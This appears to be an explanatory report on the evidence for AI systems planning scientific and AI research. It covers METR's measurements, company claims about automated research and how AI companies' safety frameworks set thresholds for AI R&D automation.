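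These cases show that AI systems can produce hypotheses worth testing, and that some can choose a sensible follow-up. They provide much less evidence of how often this happens, because most reports describe selected successes. Two successes would be impressive out of three proposals but not out of a thousand. The Chalmers paper is more useful because it also reports the failures.

A success also doesn't show which part of the system contributed most. Robin's result might have come mainly from its wide reading, its choice of cell test or the researchers who made the test work. To measure how much planning contributes, a laboratory would have to repeat the 2004 comparison, keeping the hypotheses and equipment the same while varying how experiments are chosen. The developers also have an interest in the outcome, since Google and Edison sell AI products and academic groups benefit when their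 system makes a discovery.

### Slow tests and partial answers

If AI systems propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, as some evidence suggests they already do, someone has to decide which ones to test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Most of the research team worked at Google, and the time savings are the scientists' own estimates.

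In their August 2026 review, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues explain why research planning is difficult for AI agents in biology. The agents have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but Zitnik and colleagues say the evidence for a full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

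Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and a noisy experiment points to the right one 80% of the time. One result provides about 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect test. Each result that agrees with the previous ones multiplies the odds by four, so a team needs three agreeing results to be more than 95% sure. If each experiment takes a month, this takes at least three months, and there is only a 51% chance that the first three results all point to the right explanation. A better-designed experiment that was right 95% of the time would provide about 0.71 bits, more than twice as much from a single run.

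Robots often process many samples together, so an agent has to choose a whole batch before it sees the first result. If it forgets a control, it may have to repeat the batch. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) adds that agents using expensive equipment have to weigh costs and benefits carefully.

Some physical experiments are quick enough for extensive search, though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about one every 17 minutes, and improved a light-driven catalyst sixfold. The robot had a fixed objective and a narrow range of mixtures to test, so it could rely largely on trial and error, as agents can in computing tasks guided by a metric.

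Zitnik and colleagues propose that in biomedical research, scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI continuously reviews the hypotheses and records which results bear on each one. This would leave people with one of the hardest planning decisions.

### METR's tests of research skills

AI companies can let agents run far more experiments than most laboratories, because their experiments are computer programs. In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

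METR relied on human judgement for work that no program can score. For example, its staff judged none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people in another task, grading philosophical arguments. The article attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

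Graders can reasonably disagree about what makes an evaluation useful, and METR's staff know much about their own needs that a model may not. Their judgment is good evidence that models couldn't yet replace them at this job, but weaker evidence about how well models plan research in general.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much newer models speed up human researchers. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The objective was fixed and everyone could measure progress by running time, so the experiment didn't test which group would choose better research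 questions. The same method could test this if METR replaced the script with an open-ended problem and had experts grade the results blind.

Performance inside companies looks less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of tasks their agents complete 80% of the time with estimates that extend METR's results to the same models. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam argues that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. Some of the gap could also come from differences in how the companies and METR select tasks and define success, so the ratios are only a rough comparison.

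### What AI companies report about their own research

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI says it met the goal, but it chose the definition and did the measuring itself. The definition covers only well-defined tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to choose a worthwhile question. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

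OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, a much higher rate than for research tasks lasting two to four hours. Checking a run often means spotting a known problem, while a longer research task requires more decisions.

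OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also tracks lines of code, numbers of experiments and how researchers divide their time. Counts like these can rise even if the extra experiments are poorly chosen. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% figure covers help ranging from setting the direction to fixing a small bug, so it doesn't show how much of the planning people did.

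A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could provide a lot of this help while people still steered most code changes, but his claim is harder to reconcile with an October report of no significant speed-up. The situation may have changed quickly, or an interview about new products may have encouraged a more optimistic account.

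The strongest outside evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

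The pace of research could double without any improvement in AI planning, because people can choose the directions while agents carry out the work faster. Poor planning by AI therefore might not show up as a bottleneck, even if it were holding research back severely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the question closely. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

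### Safety thresholds for automated AI research

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which levels of capability require stronger safeguards. These frameworks include automated AI research because it could make other risks arrive sooner. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems could help build more capable systems, which would then make further improvements. Dangerous capabilities might arrive before defences against them, and institutions would have less time to respond. People could also lose track of how the research works as agents do more of it.

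The frameworks define their thresholds differently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's July 2026 policy as setting two conditions for crossing a threshold. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation by AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it.

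OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "high" level at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Its "critical" level required either a superhuman research scientist or a dramatic increase in the speed of progress. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework included a level at which AI could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

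None of these definitions sets a separate standard for planning or prioritising research. The highest thresholds include planning indirectly, because a superhuman scientist or a fully automated team would need to plan well, but a research engineer can be very useful while someone else sets the agenda. Anthropic's threshold depends on how much AI automation speeds up progress, so better planning by AI would count towards it only once it had made research faster.

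A direct test of planning could give earlier warning. If agents already write the code and run the experiments, an improvement in choosing experiments could remove one of the main remaining reasons to keep people involved. Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting such an improvement because, as Chan and colleagues note, they focus mainly on software engineering and much less on generating and prioritising research ideas.

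Chan and colleagues propose that companies also track how researchers spend their time and how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions. This would show whether agents were taking over the choice of research directions, but not whether they chose well. Their most relevant proposal for testing how well agents choose is a randomised comparison of people and AI. Companies could give both the same open-ended problems and computing budget, have the same agent carry out every plan, and ask reviewers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote the plan to judge what each study found.
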